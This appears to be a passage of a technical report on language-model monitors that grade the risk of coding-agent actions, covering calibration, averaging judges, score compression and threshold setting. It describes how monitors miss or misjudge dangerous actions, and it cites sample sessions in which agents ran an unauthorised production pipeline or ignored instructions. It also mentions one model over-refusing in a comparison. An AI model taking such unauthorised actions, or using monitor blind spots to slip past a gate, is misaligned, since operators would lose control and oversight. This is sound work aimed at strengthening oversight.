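The most direct evidence about monitors comes from Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (July 2026). The researchers took real coding sessions, some collected internally and some from a public dataset, and had a language model insert a failure into each one. A filter then removed sessions that no longer looked realistic, leaving 2,904. The five types of failure were exposed credentials, exposed personal data, ignored instructions, unwanted deletions, and a broad group of other safety and security problems.

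Sixteen models then graded the sessions for severity, from 1 for no issue to 10 for catastrophic and irreversible harm to an organisation. The researchers gave each model the whole session and a rubric for the type of failure to look for, but didn't tell it what they had inserted, where, or how severe they meant it to be. The rubrics were meant to make a given score represent similar harm for every type of failure, so this scale was much clearer than the one in the first Codex gate. The models graded finished sessions, so the results are indirect evidence about gates that block single actions.

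The study compared each model's scores with a reference score using two measures. Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the cases, so it ignores harshness. Mean absolute error is the average distance from the reference in scale points, and harshness increases it. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best rank correlation, at 0.90, and Claude Sonnet 5 came close at 40% of the cost. GPT-5.5 had the smallest mean absolute error, at 0.90 points. Letting the models reason before answering raised the rank correlation of the small models by 0.06 to 0.09 but made little difference to the strongest ones, possibly because the required answer format already made them explain their scores in detail.

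The models differed in how harshly they scored. So did the essay graders in Sunkavalli's audit, where the graders' average scores spanned 219 points out of 1000. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to score high, often treating a violation as a production incident whatever the context. The Claude models tended to score low, especially when the work looked local or internal. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 usually scored the same session higher than the other models did, but their averages were still at or below the reference. Some models scored minor failures too high and serious ones too low, and adding the same number to every score can't correct both errors.

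The reference scores also came from language models, which makes the study circular. Several models scored, reviewed and corrected each reference in stages, with full information about the inserted failure. Apollo Research adjusted this process until it matched the researchers' own judgment in 99 of 100 sessions that they checked by hand. That agreement is reassuring, but it is not an independent test, because Apollo adjusted the process to achieve it. A model could do well in the study by sharing the biases of the models that produced the reference scores. Nobody compared any of the scores with real damage. The differences between models are more trustworthy than the accuracy figures, because two models that score the same session 2 and 7 disagree whatever the right answer is.

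Two of the sessions show how much scores can differ. In the first, a user asked an agent to fix a bug and write tests. The agent also ran the full production pipeline, which incurred charges and changed live data in ways that were hard to reverse. In the second, an agent saved a website token in a configuration file. Tokens of this type are publicly visible by design, and the agent correctly noted that this one was not a secret.

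| Model | Unauthorised production run (reference 8) | Public website token (reference 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | not reported | 8 |

The models mostly agreed about what had happened in the production run but disagreed about how much it mattered. Sonnet 4.6 recognised the violation but called its effects trivial, because the fix was correct and the pipeline finished without errors. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 gave the agent credit because the damage was recoverable. The GPT models put the most weight on the lack of permission. A rubric could resolve part of this disagreement by specifying whether to score the harm that occurred or the harm the action could have caused.

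GPT-5.5 gave both sessions a 7 and Sonnet 4.6 gave both a 2. With a threshold anywhere from 3 to 7, GPT-5.5 would flag both sessions and Sonnet 4.6 would flag neither, although the sessions' reference scores are six points apart. Correcting for each model's harshness would still leave its two scores equal, because both would move by the same amount. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to both reference scores, but Apollo Research recommends against using it alone because other models did better for their cost across the full dataset. The researchers picked these sessions to show how the models differ, so typical disagreements are probably smaller.

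Newer monitors can rank actions very accurately. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that gave each step of an agent's work a suspicion score from 0 to 100. In one set of tasks, the best monitor that saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning had a 97.7% chance of scoring a sabotaging step above an honest one. This figure measures discrimination, so two monitors could both reach it and still need different thresholds. The researchers left Claude Opus 5.5 out of one comparison because the model blocked too many requests, so an operator who switches models may also need a rule for cases that the new model declines to score.

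### Clear violations and matters of judgment

Agreement also depends on what the models are rating. In the coding sessions, nearly every model did better on deletions than on other failures, and most did worst on ignored instructions. A single model's rank correlation with the reference varied by up to about 0.15 between types of failure, and its mean absolute error by up to about 0.9 points.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found a similar pattern using human labels. Three people labelled 200 cases of coding-agent behaviour, and three language models then judged the same cases. The models agreed strongly with the annotators' majority label on file reading, damage to the working environment and excessive use of resources, but struggled to judge whether an agent had followed its instructions. A deletion may be visible in one command, while judging whether instructions were followed requires the model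 to track everything the agent did through a long log and compare the combined result with the request.

Disagreement can be much worse when the rubric uses a broad word like "safe". In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models answer yes-or-no questions about a chatbot's responses. On 300 English responses that gave advice in regulated fields such as finance, or helped with automated decisions, the models' verdicts on safety overlapped by 74%, but Krippendorff's α was −0.04, slightly worse than chance. On 56 responses to requests involving violence, crime and similar harms, the overlap was 92% and α was 0.60.

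Claude Haiku 4.5 seems to account for much of the disagreement about advice. It rated most of the responses unsafe because, in its view, a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields. The other judges were more lenient. If five judges called every response safe and a sixth called every response unsafe, pairs of judges would agree 67% of the time and α would be about −0.2. The judges in the study disagreed about what "safe" means, and without reference labels the study cannot show which of them were right.

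Its results on refusals may be a closer parallel to routine monitoring. Almost none of the advice responses were refusals, and the judges agreed 99.8% of the time on whether a response was one, but α was only 0.40. Two monitors could likewise agree on almost every action and still disagree about many of the rare dangerous ones.

More detailed instructions help with some judgments. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, Doshi (2026) had three older models rate chatbots' answers to 200 patient questions. The models scored six kinds of risky content from 0 to 5 by how severe the harm would be if the patient acted on the answer, using a rubric that described scores of 1, 3 and 5 for each kind. The severity scores had an α of 0.71 for dosages and 0.66 for advice about urgency, but 0.31 or lower for overconfident claims and for statements about high-alert medicines,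 which can do serious damage when people misuse them.

The rubric listed these medicines, so recognising the drug was probably not the main difficulty. A judge also had to decide whether the answer only mentioned the drug or told the patient something about using it. These disagreements can affect the overall score, because Doshi defined an answer's overall risk as its highest severity in any category. One judge's high score for an overconfident claim could therefore determine that judge's overall score for the answer, even if all three judges agreed about everything else.

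*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi et al., 2026) compared four language model judges with three experts who had psychiatric training. Both groups rated replies to 1,000 mental health conversations from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including safety. GPT-4o ranked the chatbots on empathy much as the experts did, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.84 for consistency. But it scored their empathy 0.82 points higher on average, so its ICC for absolute agreement was only 0.29.

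The judges appeared to do worst on safety and relevance. For safety, the ICC for consistency ranged from 0.26 for o4-mini to 0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the paper concludes that models cannot yet rate safety reliably. But all four judges had a smaller mean squared error on safety than on any other quality. This contradiction probably arises in part because the experts' average safety ratings for the nine chatbots ranged only from 4.46 to 4.96, compared with 3.07 to 4.51 for guidance. With ratings so close together, a small disagreement about safety could change the chatbots' order.

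The uncertainty was also large, with a 95% interval of 0.08 to 0.70 for o4-mini. The ICCs compare each chatbot's average over all the conversations, so they don't show disagreements about single replies. The study is therefore weak evidence in either direction for a monitor that has to decide about one action at a time.

Models and experts can agree closely when the criteria are specific. In *SecRespond* (2026), three models used a rubric with separate checkpoints to grade how well AI agents investigated hacked computer systems. A security expert graded a sample without seeing the models' scores. The expert and the models were within one point of each other on 98% of the checkpoints, with a quadratically weighted κ of 0.94. The models differed from one another mainly in how strict they were. However, they were grading performance rather than risk, and it is probably easier to judge whether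 an agent completed a step than how much harm an action could do.

A model's results on one kind of judgment are also a poor guide to its results on another. In *Reliability without Validity*, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges by κ on MT-Bench, but 20th on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can identify objectively correct answers. An operator mainly worried about leaked credentials should therefore compare monitors on cases that involve them.

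### Averaging different models

In the coding sessions, averaging scores from different models improved both rank correlation and mean absolute error. Apollo Research also found that adding a call to a different model almost always helped more than calling the same model again. Two cheap models together often beat one expensive model. One pair Apollo recommends, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Nano, costs about $0.044 per session, compared with $0.42 for Opus 4.8. Apollo advises against using GPT-5.4 Nano alone, however.

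Averaging scores from different models helps partly because one model's harshness can offset another's leniency. If one model scores two points too high on average and another scores one point too low, their average is only half a point too high. Averaging repeated calls to the first model would leave the score two points too high on average. Combining models also reduces errors about particular sessions, by an amount that depends on how strongly the models' errors correlate.

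Suppose *n* judges have errors with the same variance, σ², and every pair of judges has an error correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by *n*²:

[*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²] ÷ *n*² = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

The expression in the last brackets is the share of the variance that remains after averaging. If two judges' errors are independent, ρ is 0 and averaging their scores halves the variance. The errors of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had a correlation of 0.76, so averaging their scores would leave 0.76 + 0.24/2, or 88%, of the variance and reduce the typical error by only 6%. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the remaining variance below 76%.

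Errors correlated at up to 0.78 between Claude models, while the Gemini models showed no comparable family pattern. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 had a rank correlation of 0.93 with each other, higher than either had with the reference. Errors can be even more strongly correlated across repeated calls to one model. At a correlation of 0.95, which is typical of the repeated Qwen3 votes that Yang and colleagues studied, averaging two calls would leave 97.5% of the error variance of a single call.

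These correlations may overstate how much the models' mistakes overlap. The study measured each error as the difference from the reference score. If the reference for a session is two points too high, every model appears two points too low, which makes their errors look related. But mistakes in the reference can't easily explain why the pattern was strong within some model families and absent in another.

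The gains from averaging were modest. The best pair, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, had a rank correlation of 0.91 and a mean absolute error of 0.85 points. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the correlation to 0.92, and adding Gemini 2.5 Pro instead reduced the error to 0.82. Every winning combination included models from more than one company. But the researchers chose the best combinations and measured their performance on the same sessions. Sixteen models make 120 possible pairs and 560 possible trios, so luck probably contributed to the best results. Apollo Research describes the results as an upper bound.

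Several models produced the reference scores together, so an average of several models might be closer to those scores simply because it was made in a similar way. Sessions scored entirely by people would be a better test of how much averaging helps.

Later results cast some doubt on the advice to use models from different companies. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of chatbot answers. Each model chose the better answer 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Across the six leading models in the study, errors correlated about as strongly between models from different companies (0.42) as among Google's Gemini models (0.40).

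The researchers express this as an effective number of judges, which is 1 divided by the share of variance that remains. For these three models it was 1.41. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset it was 1.37. The majority vote on those pairs was right 68% of the time, slightly below the models' average individual accuracy of 71%.

Mixing strong and weak models made errors more independent but did not always give better answers. The errors of leading models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. On the general dataset, a panel of 11 judges from both groups was equivalent to 3.83 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone. On the safety pairs, the mixed panel did better than the three strong models and was right 71.3% of the time.

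*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found similar overlap on a different task. Nine models from seven families judged how two sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other, and their answers were compared with the majority view of 100 people. The nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time, so unanimous agreement among monitors would not be strong proof that an action is safe.

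Both studies used votes instead of scores, which may explain why mixing models helped less than it did in the coding sessions. A judge choosing between two answers cannot be harsh to both, so a second judge has no harshness to offset. In the coding sessions, the advantage of using different models was clearest for mean absolute error, the measure that harshness affects. Mixing models from different companies is therefore probably more useful for risk scores than for votes, provided that some of them score too high and others too low, so that averaging cancels some of the error.

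Averaging also changes which threshold is appropriate. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, one of the recommended trios, give the unauthorised production run an average score of 6 and the public token an average of 3.7. A threshold of 7 flags both sessions when GPT-5.5 works alone, but would flag neither using the trio's average. A threshold of 5 would correctly flag only the production run, but an operator would need many more scored sessions to know whether 5 was a good choice in general.

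## How much of the scale do language models use?

Language models tend to return the same few of the 101 possible scores on a scale from 0 to 100. If most of a monitor's scores fall between 20 and 45, the cause could be either the monitor or the cases. Some monitors use only part of the scale regardless of the input, which is known as scale compression. But if an agent has only listed files and run tests, its actions really are alike, and a good monitor should give them similar scores. The narrow range then comes from the sample, which is known as range restriction.

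An operator can check whether a monitor is compressing its scores or the cases carry similar risk by having it score cases that range from trivial to catastrophic. Comparing two monitors on the same cases also helps. For example, Mistral-Small 3.2 gave research proposals nearly uniform scores, but the previous version did not, which shows that 3.2 was compressing its scores.

### Counting the levels in use

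*The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a scale judges use when they grade quality. Three judges graded 15,406 chatbot responses in five formats: accept or reject, a rating from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a comparison with a fixed response, and a tournament between responses to the same prompt. The judges answered without reasoning first, and the researchers kept each judge's most likely answer.

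On the scale from 0 to 100, each judge used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible scores. Between 75% and 99.6% of the ratings were multiples of five. For one judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, four scores (85, 75, 45 and 65) made up 70% of its ratings.

Even a count of 33 overstates the detail in the scores, because a score that a judge used once counts as much as one it used thousands of times. The researchers therefore calculated an effective number of levels. If *p*ᵢ is the share of cases that received score *i*, then:

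D₂ = 1 ÷ Σ*p*ᵢ²

The sum is the chance that two randomly chosen cases have the same score. D₂ is the number of levels that would produce the same chance of a tie if the judge used them all equally often. A second version, D₁ = exp(−Σ*p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ), gives more weight to rare scores.

Suppose a monitor scores 50% of actions at 20, 30% at 40, 10% at 60 and 10% at 85. The chance of a tie is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01, or 0.36. The monitor has used four scores, but D₂ is only 2.8 and D₁ is 3.2.

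The three judges used 7 to 10 effective levels of the 0 to 100 scale by D₂, and 9 to 12 by D₁. They used 3.3 to 4.4 effective levels of the 1 to 5 scale. The 0 to 100 scale offered twenty times as many options but yielded only two to three times as many effective levels.

D₁ and D₂ are also more stable than a count of different scores. When the researchers kept only a third of the responses, the number of different scores that DeepSeek used fell from 37 to about 28, while D₁ and D₂ barely changed. They are therefore better for comparing monitors whose logs differ in length, as long as the logs contain similar cases.

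Using more levels of the scale does not by itself make a judge more accurate. A monitor that picked scores at random would have about 100 effective levels, but its scores would be unrelated to risk. Nemotron, the judge that relied least on multiples of five, also agreed least with the reference scores, which came from GPT-4 rather than people. Still, all three judges' rankings of responses matched the reference more closely on the 0–100 scale than on the 1–5 scale, so the extra levels contained some information.

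Larger models also mostly use a few numbers when they rate their own confidence. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer test questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common numbers covered 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 for 68% of the questions, which alone limits it to about two effective levels, and only 79% of those answers were correct. The models still tended to give round numbers when Dai and Wang changed the scale's end points or raised the temperature. A monitor that states a probability of harm would probably also rely on a few numbers, but the study didn't test this.

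### Where the scores crowd

Quality ratings cluster near the top of the scale. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judges rate pairs of responses, one of which GPT-4 had preferred. On a scale from 1 to 10, some judges gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 3 70B gave the preferred response a higher score in 50.1% of pairs and at least an equal score in 92.6%, so it gave both responses the same score in about 42% of pairs.

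Risk ratings can also cluster at the low end of the scale. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), human experts mostly rated cybersecurity scenarios from 3 to 5, while five language models mostly rated them from 1 to 3. Much of that gap could be due to leniency rather than use of a narrower range. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) describes clinical scores drifting towards the middle of the scale, where mistakes at the extremes matter most for deciding which patients need attention. Some models' ratings also drifted towards the middle in Apollo Research's coding sessions.

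Some apparent compression comes from noise in the human scores. The essay graders in Sunkavalli's audit averaged 62 points above the human score on the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays and 216 points below it on the strongest fifth. Each essay had only one human score, so the top fifth will include some essays that the human overrated. Even a perfect grader would score those essays lower than the human did.

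In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had judges grade 258 essays by English learners on six traits, each from 1 to 5. The human labels were 4 or 5 in 36% of cases, but none of the five judges in the main analysis gave a 4 or 5 more than 4.2% of the time. Rounding explains part of the difference, because each label was the average of two ratings, with halves rounded up, and only 25% of the individual ratings were 4 or 5.

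The researchers also fitted a line predicting each judge's grade from the human label. A slope of 1 would mean that the judge's grade rises one level for each level the label rises. The slopes ranged from 0.29 to 0.44, so when people placed one essay two levels above another, the judge typically placed it less than one level higher. Random disagreement also flattens the slope, and predicting one human rater's grade from the other's gave a slope of only 0.50. However, a judge only as noisy as a person should have had a slope above 0.50, because the human label averages two ratings and is therefore less noisy than a single rating.

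Harshness reduced exact agreement with the labels more than compression did. Adding one level to every grade raised the judges' exact agreement from 13–30% to 47–60%, without making the slopes steeper, apart from small effects at the ends of the scale. Compression also preserved much of the ranking. One judge, a classifier-like model called Jev, ranked the essays about as well as a single human rater did.

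An operator can offset compression by lowering a gate's threshold, but the monitor's noise then matters more. If a monitor's score is 30 plus 0.4 times the score an action deserves, a threshold of 62 corresponds to 80 on the intended scale, and a random error of 6 points corresponds to an error of 15.

### What clusters do to a threshold

When scores cluster, moving the threshold can't finely adjust how many actions are flagged. In this invented example, a monitor rates 1,000 actions using only six different scores.

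| Score | Actions with this score | Actions blocked if the threshold is this score |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 620 | 1,000 |
| 25 | 210 | 380 |
| 45 | 80 | 170 |
| 65 | 50 | 90 |
| 75 | 25 | 40 |
| 85 | 15 | 15 |

Every threshold from 76 to 85 blocks the same 15 actions, but a threshold of 75 blocks 40. Changing the rule from "above 75" to "75 or above" would also raise the number from 15 to 40. An operator who tried only 84 and 78 would see no difference and might wrongly conclude that the exact setting hardly matters.

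Clusters also limit how many actions a threshold can block. If 40 actions scored above 65 and 50 scored exactly 65, lowering the threshold to 65 raises the number blocked from 40 to 90. A team with time to review 60 could take the top 40 and 20 of the 50 that scored 65, but it would have to choose those 20 without using the scores. Gondara and colleagues found that two or more responses shared the top score for 40% to 47% of prompts on a scale from 0 to 100, and for 77% to 78% with accept or reject.

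An update to the monitor can move a whole cluster of scores across the threshold. If a new version of the monitor in the table gave 80 instead of 75, a gate set at 80 would block 25 more actions, although their scores had risen by only five points.

Common statistics can hide ties. Kendall's τ measures how often two raters put pairs of cases in the same order. Suppose the correct ranking of three actions, from worst to least bad, is A, B, C, and a monitor flags A and B but not C. It orders two of the three pairs correctly and ties the third, so τₐ, which divides by all the pairs, is 0.67. τ_b, which partly discounts ties, is 0.82. Yet a reviewer with time for only one flagged action would pick the worst one only half the time. Gondara and colleagues found that accept-or-reject had the highest τ_b of the five formats for two of the three judges.

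### Samples that are too narrow or too wide

Range restriction lowers the correlation between scores and outcomes as well as the reliability of the scores, even for a monitor that uses its whole scale. Let *r* be the correlation across all cases, and let *u* be the SD of the scores in the restricted sample divided by their SD across all cases. The correlation in the restricted sample is then:

r′ = ru ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

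We can derive the formula by scaling the scores and outcomes so that each has an SD of 1 across all cases. If their relationship is linear, the outcome is *r* times the score plus scatter with a variance of 1 − *r*². In the restricted sample, the variance of the scores falls to *u*², but the scatter stays the same. The covariance is therefore *ru*², and the variance of the outcomes is *r*²*u*² + 1 − *r*². Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the formula.

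Suppose a monitor's scores correlate at 0.80 with the harm that actions cause, but people investigate only the actions that the gate escalates, whose scores have 0.4 times the SD of all scores. The correlation among the investigated actions is then 0.32 ÷ √(0.36 + 0.1024), or 0.47. An operator who looked only at these cases could discard a good monitor. Also reviewing some randomly chosen low-scoring actions would show how the monitor does on the rest.

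If the monitor instead compressed its scores by multiplying each one by 0.4, the SD would shrink just as much, but the correlation would stay at 0.80. An analyst therefore needs to know why the spread is small before correcting for it. Running the formula in reverse raises a correlation of 0.47 to 0.80, which is right for a narrow sample but wrong if the monitor compressed its scores on a representative sample, where 0.47 would already be correct.

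The opposite error occurs when a test set contains only blatant attacks and plainly harmless actions. If a monitor has a correlation of 0.50 on ordinary traffic and the test set doubles the SD of its scores, the formula gives a correlation of 0.76. Such a test set can also make discrimination look too good, because a monitor that ranks an attempt to wipe a server above a request to list files may still be unable to rank two ambiguous database changes.

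Both effects appear in studies of judges. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a judge and human experts both gave nearly top marks for how actionable the advice was. Their scores varied so little that a significant correlation was unlikely, and none was found. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used 300 responses chosen to cover low, middle and high judge scores, and cautions that this wider range increases the measured agreement between judges and people.

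The formula is only a rough guide for monitors. It assumes that the relationship is a straight line, that the scatter is equal at every score, and that the scores themselves determined which cases entered the sample. The first two assumptions probably do not hold for harm from agents' actions, because almost all actions cause no harm and a few cause a lot.

### Scores from the model's probabilities

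Instead of taking only the score that a model outputs, software can use the probabilities of all the possible scores to calculate an expected score:

expected score = Σ *s* × P(*s*)

For example, if a monitor assigns an action a 73% probability of scoring 75 and a 27% probability of scoring 85, the action's expected score is 77.7. If the probabilities for another action are 55% and 45%, its expected score is 79.5. The expected score therefore separates two actions that would tie if each were given its most likely score, 75.

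Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that expected scores were more accurate than single most likely answers in 92 of 120 tests of quality judgments. When GPT-4o scored responses separately, its most likely scores were tied for 17% of pairs on a nine-level scale and 20% on a 99-level scale. Expected scores picked the better response in about 72% of those ties, so they recovered information that a finer scale had not.

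In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) combined expected scores with a 100-point scale. They counted how often a judge's scores for two responses conflicted with its own direct comparison of them. The conflict rate fell from 23.3% to 14.9% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 28.0% to 22.6% for GPT-4o. A tie counted as a conflict whenever the direct comparison had a winner, so some of the improvement comes from having fewer ties.

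The formula printed in *TrustJudge* gives wrong scores if copied literally, because it applies the exponential function to probabilities, although the accompanying text describes logits. On a scale from 1 to 100, it would return about 51 even if the model put all its probability on 90. Software that already has the probabilities of the valid scores only needs to divide each one by their total.

Expected scores don't work for every model. Girrbach and colleagues found that using them raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B on pairs from 76% to 80%, but lowered that of Qwen3 14B from 74% to 64%. Prometheus, a model trained specifically as a judge, did not follow the required answer format at all. For Qwen3 and Prometheus, the researchers got better results from a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. Expected scores helped Llama separate close cases, but its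 correlation with the reference ratings was about the same with either scoring method.

Expected scores do not eliminate compression. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, the version of Jev that used expected levels had a slope of 0.29, the flattest of the five judges. An expected score can even add compression, because it reaches the end of the scale only if the model puts all its probability there. If a monitor assigns 80% probability to a rating of 95 and 20% to a rating of 40, its expected score is 84. Switching to expected scores therefore means choosing a new threshold.

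Reasoning before answering reduces the benefit, which is a serious limitation for monitors that have to work through a long session. Once a model has written out an argument for a score, it puts most of the probability on that score. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that brief reasoning cut the typical standard deviation of GPT-4o's score probabilities from about 10% of the scale to 4%. The remaining spread shows how uncertain the model is after that particular argument, even if another run would have argued for a different score.

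Some safety classifiers use a simpler version, the probability of the word "unsafe". In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether moderation models could adapt to strict, moderate and loose rules about harmful content. Even with a new threshold for each set of rules, Qwen3Guard's F1 on user prompts fell from 83.0 under the strict rules to 67.1 under the loose ones. Part of that fall was unavoidable, because the loose rules made 25% of cases unsafe instead of 50%, and F1 tends to fall when unsafe cases are rarer. But on the same cases, F1 fell only from 84.0 to 78.3 for FlexGuard, a model trained to score severity from 0 to 100. The likely reason is that the probability of "unsafe" measures how sure a model is that content breaks one particular set of rules, and content can clearly break those rules without being severe.

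Many hosted models do not provide these probabilities. Ding and colleagues asked the closed models in their study for a verdict instead, and Dai and Wang describe a wider shift towards asking models to state a number. An operator can still estimate the expected score by averaging several scores sampled at a temperature above 0. This also captures differences between runs of reasoning, but it costs more and leaves some noise. A gate set at 80 would wrongly block the action with an expected score of 77.7 on 27% of attempts if it used one sampled score, on about 13% if it used an average of five, and never if it used the exact probabilities.

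## Do the scale's numbers and labels change the judgment?

In experiments, models often place the same case at a different point between the ends of a scale when only the scale's numbers, labels or layout change. An operator who moves a monitor from a 0–10 scale to a 0–100 scale may therefore not get the same decisions by multiplying the threshold by ten. Almost all of these experiments concern the quality or correctness of answers, so applying them to risk scores is an inference.

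### What scale anchors are for

A scale anchor ties a number to a description, so that raters who see the same thing have a reason to give the same number. The best-known method for writing anchors comes from personnel psychology. In 1963, Patricia Cain Smith and L. M. Kendall proposed what became known as behaviourally anchored rating scales, which illustrate points on the scale with examples of what workers do. A supervisor compares a nurse's conduct in an emergency with these examples, instead of deciding whether the nurse is "good" in an emergency.

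Most of the work comes before anyone uses the scale. People who know the job collect incidents of good and bad work and sort them into groups, such as handling emergencies or keeping records. Other experts then sort the same incidents again, and the developers discard any incident that too few of these experts put in its original group. Finally, experts rate how good or bad each remaining incident is, and the developers keep the ones whose ratings vary little. That last step would be especially useful for a monitor, because an incident that one engineer rates 3 out of 10 and another rates 9 can't serve as a model's example of an 8.

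Here are two possible scale anchors for an 8 on a severity scale from 1 to 10:

- **Vague:** "8 = very severe."
- **Behavioural:** "8 = The agent changes or deletes live data that other people rely on, and recovery would take specialists more than a day. Score the damage the action could have caused, even if it happened to cause none. Example: the agent runs an untested script on the live customer database instead of on a copy."

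The behavioural version specifies whether to count harm that could have happened but didn't. The models in Apollo Research's study disagreed about this when rating the unauthorised production run. The behavioural version also leaves out whether the user gave permission, which a separate rating can cover.

Research on human raters gives such scales only modest support. A 1974 study of nurses at two hospitals, *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed in One Setting and Used in Another*, compared Smith and Kendall's format with a simpler numbered scale. Raters agreed with each other slightly more when they used the behavioural format, but they were less lenient and distinguished better between strong and weak performers when they used the simpler scale. The study's explanation is that some examples didn't fit the new setting and that the raters hadn't helped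 write them. Similarly, scale anchors about databases might do little to help a monitor that watches an agent shop online.

The wording of the labels can also shift the whole distribution of scores. *Effects of verbally labeled anchor points on the distributional parameters of rating measures* found that the usual labels for job performance are more negative than people believe, which pushes ratings towards the top of the scale. A monitor's labels could instead push scores down. If a 10 means "catastrophic and irreversible", few real actions will qualify, and a gate with a threshold of 9 may almost never block anything.

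Researchers have started to put behaviourally anchored scales into prompts. In *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026), GPT-4o received definitions and examples for six criteria and scored each piece of feedback from 1 to 5 on each criterion. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), however, found that detailed instructions made judges less sensitive to changes in the prompt but hardly improved how well their scores separated better responses from worse ones.

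### Thirteen ranges for the same answers

In November, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, tested the effect of the numbers alone. GPT-5-mini answered 2,284 questions and tasks in mathematics, science, programming, instruction following and open-ended conversation. It then graded its own answers on 13 ranges, including 0–5, 0–100 and oddities such as −3.7 to 8.9. The answers, the criteria and the rest of the prompt stayed the same. To compare the ranges, the researchers converted every score to a position between 0 and 100:

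normalised score = 100 × (score − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

Across the 12 other ranges, 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 normalised points from the same answer's score on the 0–5 scale, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. Rounding explains some of this, because one step on the 0–5 scale equals 20 normalised points. A judge that rounds to whole numbers can therefore be up to 10 points off, and rounding on the other scale can add to the gap. About 10% of scores differed by more than 10 points on each of the familiar 0–10, 0–50, 0–100 and 0–1000 scales, compared with 24% on a range from 0.74 to 1.48.

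The type of task also mattered. When the researchers added two more sets of open-ended tasks, an average of 19.9% of scores changed on tasks that required judgment, such as writing, compared with 11.8% on tasks with checkable answers. Rating risk is usually more like the tasks that require judgment.

The clearest cause appeared in a follow-up test with ranges that end just above a familiar number.

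| Range | Most common score | Normalised score | Share of answers with that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 5.0 | 100 | 78.9% |
| 6.0 to 7.0 | 7.0 | 100 | 77.9% |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 80 | 58.5% |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 90 | 32.9% |
| 3.33 to 4.07 | 4.07 | 100 | 38.9% |

On the scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave most answers a 7.0, which the formula converts to 100 × (7.0 − 6.2) ÷ 1.0, or 80. But the same model had given nearly four-fifths of these answers full marks on the 0–5 scale, so the 7.0 probably stood for the top score. On an equally wide scale from 6.0 to 7.0, where 7.0 was the maximum, the discrepancy disappeared. Rounding to a whole number doesn't fully explain the pattern, since the most common score on the scale from 3.33 to 4.07 was 4.07, not 4.0.

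The researchers removed much of the distortion by adding an instruction that anchored both ends of the scale, telling the judge to give 7.2 to a perfect answer and 6.2 to a completely wrong one. On a set of mathematics problems, the share of scores that differed from those on the 0–5 scale by more than 10 points fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On open-ended chat questions, it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, perhaps because it is much less clear what a perfect answer would be. Listing every permitted score helped less on both.

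An operator would have no good reason to choose a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, but a gate can fail in the same way on an ordinary scale. If a monitor typically scores a plainly dangerous action at 95, a threshold of 96 lets that action through. A prompt that specifies which actions deserve 100 might prevent this.

Changing the scale's range affected the scores much more than the ranking. When GPT-5-mini graded answers from eight models, the models finished in the same order on all six ranges tested, even though one range lowered the average score on the chat questions by 9.8 points. The rankings were based on averages over hundreds of answers, so they don't show that the order of individual answers was equally stable.

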